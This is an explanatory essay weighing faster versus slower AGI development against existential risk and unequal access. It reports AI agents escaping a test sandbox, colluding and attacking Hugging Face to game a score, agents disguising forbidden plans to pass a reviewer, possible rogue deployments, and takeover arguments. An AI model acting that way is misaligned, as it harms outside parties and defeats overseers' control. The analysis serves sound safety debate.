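# Should AGI Development Be Accelerated or Slowed? Existential Risk and Unequal Access

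## What is being sped up or slowed, and what do the two worries claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and people inside and outside these companies disagree about how fast to go. Some fear that AGI built in a hurry could end humanity or permanently cripple it. Others are more afraid that a few firms or states will hold advanced AI while everyone else goes without. Many people see the fear of catastrophe as a reason to slow down and the fear of exclusion as a reason to hurry, but some people with each fear draw the opposite conclusion.

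### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time and the work of surpassing it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If everyone survived but lived under a regime that nobody could ever remove, that would count as such a loss.

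There is no agreed definition of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test AI systems with the cognitive batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists objections to both definitions, including that human cognition is itself not general in any meaningful way. The choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems that researchers tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires parity across the whole human profile, and those systems were strong on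 knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories.

The dispute over pace mostly doesn't depend on whether a system counts as AGI, since both the dangers and the advantages come from particular abilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The harm to those companies was the same whether or not the agents were AGI. Likewise, a firm whose models do most of its research has an enormous lead over its rivals even if the models would fail a memory test. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on development in *People must remain in control of the future*, based on measured capability, mainly a model's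 skill at predicting text, rather than the label AGI.

### Three speeds

Arguments about pace conflate frontier capability, deployment and diffusion, which can speed up or slow down separately. Frontier capability rises as developers train better systems. Deployment happens when a developer puts a system to use or lets others use it. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI to more people, firms and countries. "Pace" on its own usually means how fast frontier capability rises.

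Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is an example of how far capability and deployment can diverge. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. The company had delayed the release of a new model, which holds back deployment, and would put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) another one by at least six weeks, which holds back capability. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, but it still alarmed cryptographers. The company's best systems were therefore well ahead of what the public could use.

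Diffusion was even further behind. At a conference in September, Amodei estimated that businesses had taken up only 5 to 10 per cent of AI's value, according to *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The figure is rough and second-hand, and it suits his argument for slowing frontier development. If it is roughly right, though, businesses could keep gaining from AI for a long time without any new models.

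It matters whether a proposal would change the speed of research or of public release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would keep a dangerous tool from criminals. It would do little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the July break-out, which happened during a test. It would also widen the gap between what the company and everyone else can do, so people worried about unequal access might like it least.

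"Slowing down" is also ambiguous. A pause halts frontier development for a fixed or open-ended time, while pacing only slows it. The executives who spoke about this in 2026 mostly meant pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he was not asking anyone to halt training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants progress that is rapid "but slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Headlines tend to omit the distinction. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) covers an Anthropic blog post that asked for an agreement to pause or at least slow down.

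### Four kinds of access

Access, like pace, can mean several things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) observed that AI companies were using "democratisation" for four different aims, which led people to talk past one another. Their list can also be used to sort the complaints about unequal access.

People have access to *use* when they can run a tool themselves, which depends on its price, an internet connection and the skill it requires. Seger and colleagues give the example of medical advice for people who cannot afford or reach a doctor.

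Access to *the means to build* is harder to get. Building a model takes specialised chips, data, engineers and often the weights of an existing model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, but they had funding from the French government, and the company Hugging Face coordinated them. Weights can also spread without their owner's permission. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them to the public a week later.

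People can receive a *share of the gains* without using the technology. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Taxes or a binding promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits could spread that value.

The last is *a say in decisions* about what companies build and who may use it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that this is what democratising AI requires, especially where a decision affects society as a whole. They propose milestones for judging how democratic a developer's decisions have become.

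More of one kind of access can mean less of another. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from running an AI tool for discovering drugs, and a poisoner could modify it slightly to design toxins. A society could restrict the tool to licensed laboratories and still sell the resulting medicines to everyone, which would spread the benefits while limiting use. Or voters might decide that nobody should publish the weights of a dangerous model, which would give people a say in decisions about AI but make it harder for them to build it. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider use, wider development and wider profits are not good in themselves, and that democratic decisions should settle the trade-offs. That seems right, but it leaves open who votes. The citizens of the country that hosts the laboratories are a small part of the people affected.

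### The two worries

The worry about existential risk comes to this:

AI systems more capable than people may pursue goals that nobody intended, and people may be unable to correct or stop them. If developers build such systems before they know how to align and control them, humanity could go extinct or permanently lose control over the future.

And the worry about unequal access:

> Advanced AI will give whoever controls it large advantages in wealth, knowledge and force, and only a few people may control it. Everyone else could go without the benefits and, in time, lose the power to check those who control the AI.

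Neither thesis alone implies that AGI development should be faster or slower. Either conclusion requires a further premise, such as that extra time would go into useful safety work or that newer models make older ones cheap enough for everybody. Most of the disagreement is about such premises.

The two theses also overlap in one case. A small group that used AI to gain irreversible power would cause an existential catastrophe in the sense defined above, even without a misaligned AI. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman addressed both worries in their November memo. They credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

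### Four positions on pace

Crossing the two worries with the two directions gives a grid. The names are examples, and some fit their cell better than others.

| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **For safety's sake** | Technological progress secures human survival, and many competing AGIs keep one another in check (Guillaume Verdon) | Capability is outrunning work on alignment and control, which needs time to catch up (Dario Amodei) |
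| **For access's sake** | Rules that slow development favour giant firms over small builders (David Sacks) | AI should not advance further until it is under democratic control (PauseAI) |

Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer, is one of the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement's earliest known trace is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, one of whom, "Beff Jezos", *Forbes* identified as Verdon the following year. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about extinction from AI. The name also borrows from the older accelerationism of the philosopher Nick Land, who wanted capitalism and technology to intensify until they transformed society. Followers of e/acc hold that unrestricted technological progress will solve poverty,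 war and climate change. They generally consider the existential risk from AGI negligible, and say that even if it weren't, free markets would contain it better than a government regulator could. Verdon wants civilisation to use ever more energy and to spread consciousness through the universe, and he would count machine minds as part of that. So the survival he has in mind need not leave people in charge, whereas most people in this debate take safety to mean that people survive and stay in charge.

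Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia defend speed against the charge that it is dangerous, but they don't go as far as Verdon, who sees speed itself as the protection. Zuckerberg expects competition to push companies towards safe models, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He reasons that customers will choose agents they can trust and that developers face heavy liability for harm, so laboratories that neglect alignment will fall behind. Huang's advice is to "run as fast as you can" and to stop when a product seems out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

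Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan for pacing "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but makers of small custom models cannot. Ya Libnan cites the long-standing reply from safety advocates that small models anyone can download and modify carry their own dangers. Sacks's argument is against one way of slowing down, and it does not show that faster frontier development would bring AI to more people.

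The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants to stop the development of more powerful general systems at least until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its first concern is extinction, so it belongs in the safety row too, but its demand for democratic control is about access. Amodei makes a milder version of the point when he welcomes the time that pacing would give for public deliberation. On access, Sacks is talking about the means to build and PauseAI about a say in decisions, so both could be right even though their answers seem opposed.

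People also change positions on the grid or hold several at once. Amodei has talked about slowing down, but he also thinks that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Axios described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration in a report where he also acknowledged that society might need time to strengthen its defenses against new capabilities.

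### How the dispute took shape

The vocabulary of this debate predates the companies. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay that defined and classified existential risks, including badly programmed superintelligence. In 2003 he estimated how many future lives are lost when technology is delayed, but nonetheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. The question reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Effective accelerationism, which had begun ten months earlier, became the best-known answer to such calls that year. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"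 that several newspapers read as a statement of the movement's views. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a shorter and stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

In 2026 the calls for a slowdown started coming from the people building the systems. Anthropic asked for a coordinated slowdown or pause in June. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, a figure quoted by Willison (2026), signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was more cautious than its title. Its signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The campaign for access was under way at the same time.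 Only days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. In his first essay, published in September, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, four years to the day after the launch of ChatGPT, Amodei asked Congress for legislation, while Altman and Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence.

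## Why might building AGI quickly endanger humanity?

The argument that AGI could end humanity doesn't require a machine that hates people. It has four premises:

1. AI systems that outmatch people in planning and research may come soon.
2. No one can yet ensure what such systems aim at.
3. A failure at that level might be irreversible.
4. Haste leaves less time to find and fix faults.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the strongest version of the argument that AGI endangers humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers do not write an AI's behaviour as they write ordinary software. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses the drives that the system picks up on the way. Yudkowsky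 and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but people now satisfy that taste with calorie-free soda. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise want things that nobody planned. Almost any large ambition would be easier to achieve if it took the energy and matter that people live on and stopped them from switching it off. They expect it to win the resulting conflict with humanity because it would be better than people at strategy and technology.

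In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio makes a more moderate case. He thinks a way to control superintelligence may exist, and that people could benefit immensely if they found it and also kept anyone from abusing the technology. He objects that companies are racing ahead without it. With so much at stake, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. His case can survive objections that would defeat Yudkowsky and Soares's, because he only has to show that nobody can confidently rule out disaster, while they have to show that it is nearly certain.

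### How soon could AI outmatch people?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this length grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours for software and research tasks between January and August 2025. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

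Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, doubts that this trend leads to human-level intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text, and the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls them "not a viable path". He has long argued that they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. Bengio replies that it doesn't matter how a system achieves its results, and that a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. Matching the best AI researchers would be enough, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies without rest. LeCun may well be right about household robots, but his objection is weaker against a system that only has to do AI research, most of which happens on computers. If language models fail and another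 method succeeds, the danger would still come, but later.

When AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for an AI that designs its successor entirely on its own, and the company stresses that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to an index the company published in September 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI could lead a lot of work without making the whole company faster.

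METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's in-house index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used for training) did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

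METR hedged all this heavily. The true figure could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic also cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

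The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that progress was not accelerating, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Public data give him some support. In September, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lorica notes that METR's own estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. Naam wrote before METR had published on those models. The case for acceleration therefore rests on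 one company's systems, which outsiders cannot test.

Even a doubled pace need not feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of extra research effort;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
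- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one, because each gain in capability then produces at least an equal gain in the next round. As a simplified example, suppose that one extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research 15 per cent more productive, and that algorithms become 15 per cent more efficient as a result. On the economists' estimates, each 1 per cent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so 15 per cent adds roughly one point, just enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also put the threshold at about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising.

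By their estimate, AI speeds up AI research but has not yet set off a runaway process. It could stay that way because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, and an AI might become very good at raising benchmark scores without getting much better at anything else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also places the threshold at the point where gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than at any particular level of intelligence. Both papers depend on how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research, which nobody has measured.

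Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more alarming conclusion from METR's findings. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so a doubling of overall progress means that algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, and accounting for this brings Cotra's estimate to roughly a tenfold boost to each researcher. If that boost kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

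In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff reported a boost of about 12 times. This seems to confirm her figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Cotra and Cunningham both work at METR, so their estimates are less independent of its report than three separate publications would suggest. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. I think all this supports "may come soon" quite well.

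 It doesn't establish that a runaway process has begun.

### Can developers control what an AI aims at?

Developers can tell an AI only approximately what they want. Bengio describes a system with a main goal and a set of safety instructions in ordinary language. The system behaves as intended when the goal is easy to reach within the instructions. When the goal is hard to reach, the system searches for loopholes that satisfy the wording of the instructions but not their intent, and a more capable system would find more of them.

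The best-documented example so far is from July 2026, when agents broke out of OpenAI's cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

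Nobody at OpenAI wanted the incident to happen, so it is strong evidence that developers can't yet ensure what goals their systems pursue. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The test called for hacking, which made an attack more likely than it would be in everyday use, and some 500 agents took no part. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The agents were trying to get a better score, and METR's account gives no reason to think they wanted to harm people. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that their argument doesn't require malice, only a system that treats people as obstacles. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his personal forecast, and even such a disaster would fall far short of extinction.

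Before the attack, METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge.

The argument that AGI could endanger humanity depends on AI persistently pursuing targets against its developer's wishes, whether or not that counts as "wanting" something. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen gave one reason for accelerationists' confidence: AI is a machine that isn't alive, so it will no more develop a wish to kill people than a toaster will. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive either, but they persistently pursued a target against their developer's wishes.

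Zuckerberg trusts the market to punish unsafe products. Bengio responds to arguments like this by saying that profit and public safety often conflict, as they did with fossil fuels and with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. A company that causes a catastrophe suffers only part of the harm, however badly it is hurt.

### Could people recover from a failure?

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't be able to do this with superintelligence. Developers can study and correct a system while it is too weak to resist them, but their methods must then work on one strong enough to escape, and they can't safely test the methods on such a system beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

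Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods, and hospitals or banks will have to reorganise around AI too. People adopt new tools especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

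Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI that plans brilliantly may still be able to do little unless someone gives it money, equipment or authority. People would not give these to a system that had not proved itself in less important work, and a system that misread simple instructions would fail long before it had the power to threaten anyone. Safety also does not depend on perfect alignment, because operators can limit what a system can access, monitor what it does and build in ways to shut it off.

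This explains well how AI spreads through hospitals and banks, but it fits AI laboratories less well. A company that uses AI to build AI doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that adoption there has been fast. The Hugging Face attack also showed that agents don't always wait for people to grant them access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that weak containment caused the attack, and that they recommend better containment.

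The two sides narrowed their disagreement in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. The "normal technology" objection is therefore mostly about timing, and it would be much weaker if AI research began to accelerate uncontrollably inside a laboratory.

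Some accelerationists argue instead that if many people have their own AGI, the good systems will defeat the bad ones. Bengio objects that a well-meaning owner's AI may still behave badly, and that a majority of good systems could still lose if attack is easier than defence. An engineered disease, for example, could spread for some time before anyone found a cure. People rarely use such weapons in war because the disease might also kill them, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI.

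No experiment can settle whether a failure would be irreversible without risking such a failure. The nearest evidence is that people did stop the July attack, though it took them a while. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI only found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. The week's delay was harmless with those agents, but it would matter more with agents that could use the time to copy themselves elsewhere.

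### Does haste make the danger worse?

If a hidden fault takes six months to find and a company releases a new generation of models every year, its developers can repair each generation before building the next. If the company doubles its pace, the next generation is ready by the time they find the fault, and that generation may have inherited it. Competition also tempts developers to skip the search.

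Checking already appears to lag behind building. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Governments are even slower, since laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, as Bengio points out. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and 30 countries back, appeared in January 2025 and needed an update before the end of the year.

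Faster AI progress could also speed up the search for faults, since the same assistants that write training code can test models. Moving fast would add little risk if safety research sped up as much as everything else, but that seems doubtful at present. METR measured the acceleration on tasks with clear answers, and whether an AI secretly has the wrong goal is among the hardest research questions to answer clearly. An assistant with the wrong goal would also be a poor choice for testing models. How much a slower pace would improve safety depends on how developers used the time.

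### How likely do experts think it is?

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts ran its largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI venues. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. A 2022 survey with 738 participants had the same median.

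Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. He has also said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he lowered it because other experts were less worried.

These numbers are weak evidence, partly because answers to the 2023 survey were inconsistent. Some participants were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. That was higher than the median for the broader question, which covered AI causing such a disaster in any way, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. The forecasts of progress were also inconsistent. Participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047,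 but those asked about full automation of every occupation put the even chance at 2116. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

Skill at building AI is also different from skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimate. The superforecasters' good record may not extend to AI, since they also thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so that July.

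Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance, so a precise-looking percentage is really a feeling. Bengio agrees that the surveys can't determine policy alone, but he thinks experts' intuitions carry some information. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do, because a 5 per cent chance is not minute and extinction is worth preventing even if the loss is finite. That reply depends on the figure being roughly right, which the surveys are too unreliable to establish. Most of the support for it has to come from evidence about what AI systems can do and how well their developers control them.

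## Would slowing down lower that danger?

Extra time makes AGI safer only if people use it well and no other disaster strikes first. Supporters of a slowdown want the time for alignment research, testing, security, new laws and public debate. Opponents argue that safety researchers need better models to study, that other dangers would grow during the wait, or that capabilities would jump suddenly when development restarted.

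### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have come too early. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and hack, so researchers can look for the training that causes this behaviour and try to correct it. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. This is one executive's judgement, but the July attack supports his claim that researchers now have something to study.

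Pacing would also give companies time to safeguard each model and outside evaluators time to check their work. But a slowdown achieves little if a thief can take the best model and carry on without the safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned in 2024 that security at AI laboratories was so poor that China could steal key breakthroughs, according to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*.

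Changes in laws and public debate depend more on time than on what the newest model can do. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, thinks even a short delay could be valuable for this reason. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that relations between countries change often and that public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading. A one-year delay might therefore give people time to come to accept a longer one. But Grace adds that if safety research works better on more advanced AI, and developers can delay for only a limited time, they should save the delay for later. Amodei's 2023 view fits this advice, though nobody knows in advance which year is late enough.

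### Could safety research speed up too?

AI already does some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked its score, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

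The leading method for each fault also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

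In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least on faults that people already know how to measure.

The agents improved quickly because they could find out from a test within the hour whether a method had worked. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few they tried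 to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Alignment research that wrongly appears finished would be worse than research that is slow. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment consists of vague tasks whose results people can't easily check. Even AI agents that weren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contained a critical mistake. Developers would then go ahead with false confidence, whereas they would know not to proceed if the agents had simply failed to find a solution.

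Automation makes a month of delay more valuable in one respect, because AI agents can try hundreds of ideas in that time. But people still have to write tests for faults that don't have them yet and check results that no test can score. That work is probably the bottleneck, and slowing frontier AI development would give people more time for it.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger that delay affects in opposite ways. People face a *state risk* for as long as they stay in a dangerous situation, so each further year in a world with nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. A *transition risk* comes with a particular change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Delaying the change doesn't in itself increase this risk, and it gives people time to reduce it. If an aligned superintelligence could then protect humanity from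 most other dangers, delay would lower the transition risk but leave people exposed to the state risks for longer.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For the other dangers he used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics, asteroids and similar dangers add only about 0.003 per cent a year, so if these were the only other dangers, people could wait for centuries. But Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, and McAleese estimated that engineered pandemics and other new technologies together add about 8 per cent over the century, or a little under 0.1 per cent a year. That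 total is close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI.

A simple illustrative calculation shows how such numbers affect the best length of a delay. Suppose that AGI launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the yearly existential risk from everything else is *h*. Suppose also that each year of safety work cuts the remaining AI risk by a fixed proportion, *s*, and that a successful launch ends the other risks.

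If the AI risk has fallen to *p*, waiting longer reduces it at a rate of *s* × *p* a year. Waiting also lowers the chance of survival by *h* × (1 − *p*) a year, because another catastrophe could happen first, which makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Survival is most likely if the launch comes when the two rates are equal, which happens when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*).

| Other risk per year (*h*) | Yearly cut in AI risk (*s*) | AI risk at the best launch date | Wait | Chance of survival |
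|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 46 years | 94% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 18 years | 98% |
| 1% | 5% | 16.7% | 4 years | 80% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 7 years | 89% |

An immediate launch would give an 80 per cent chance of survival in every row. Most of the difference between a 46-year wait and a 7-year one comes from the background risk. Raising it tenfold, with nothing else changed, cuts the best wait from 46 years to about 4. Faster safety work brings the AI risk down sooner, but it also makes each further year of waiting more productive. It shortens the best wait from 46 years to 18 when the background risk is low, but lengthens it from 4 years to 7 when that risk is high. If *h* is 1 per cent and safety work cuts the AI risk by less than 4 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

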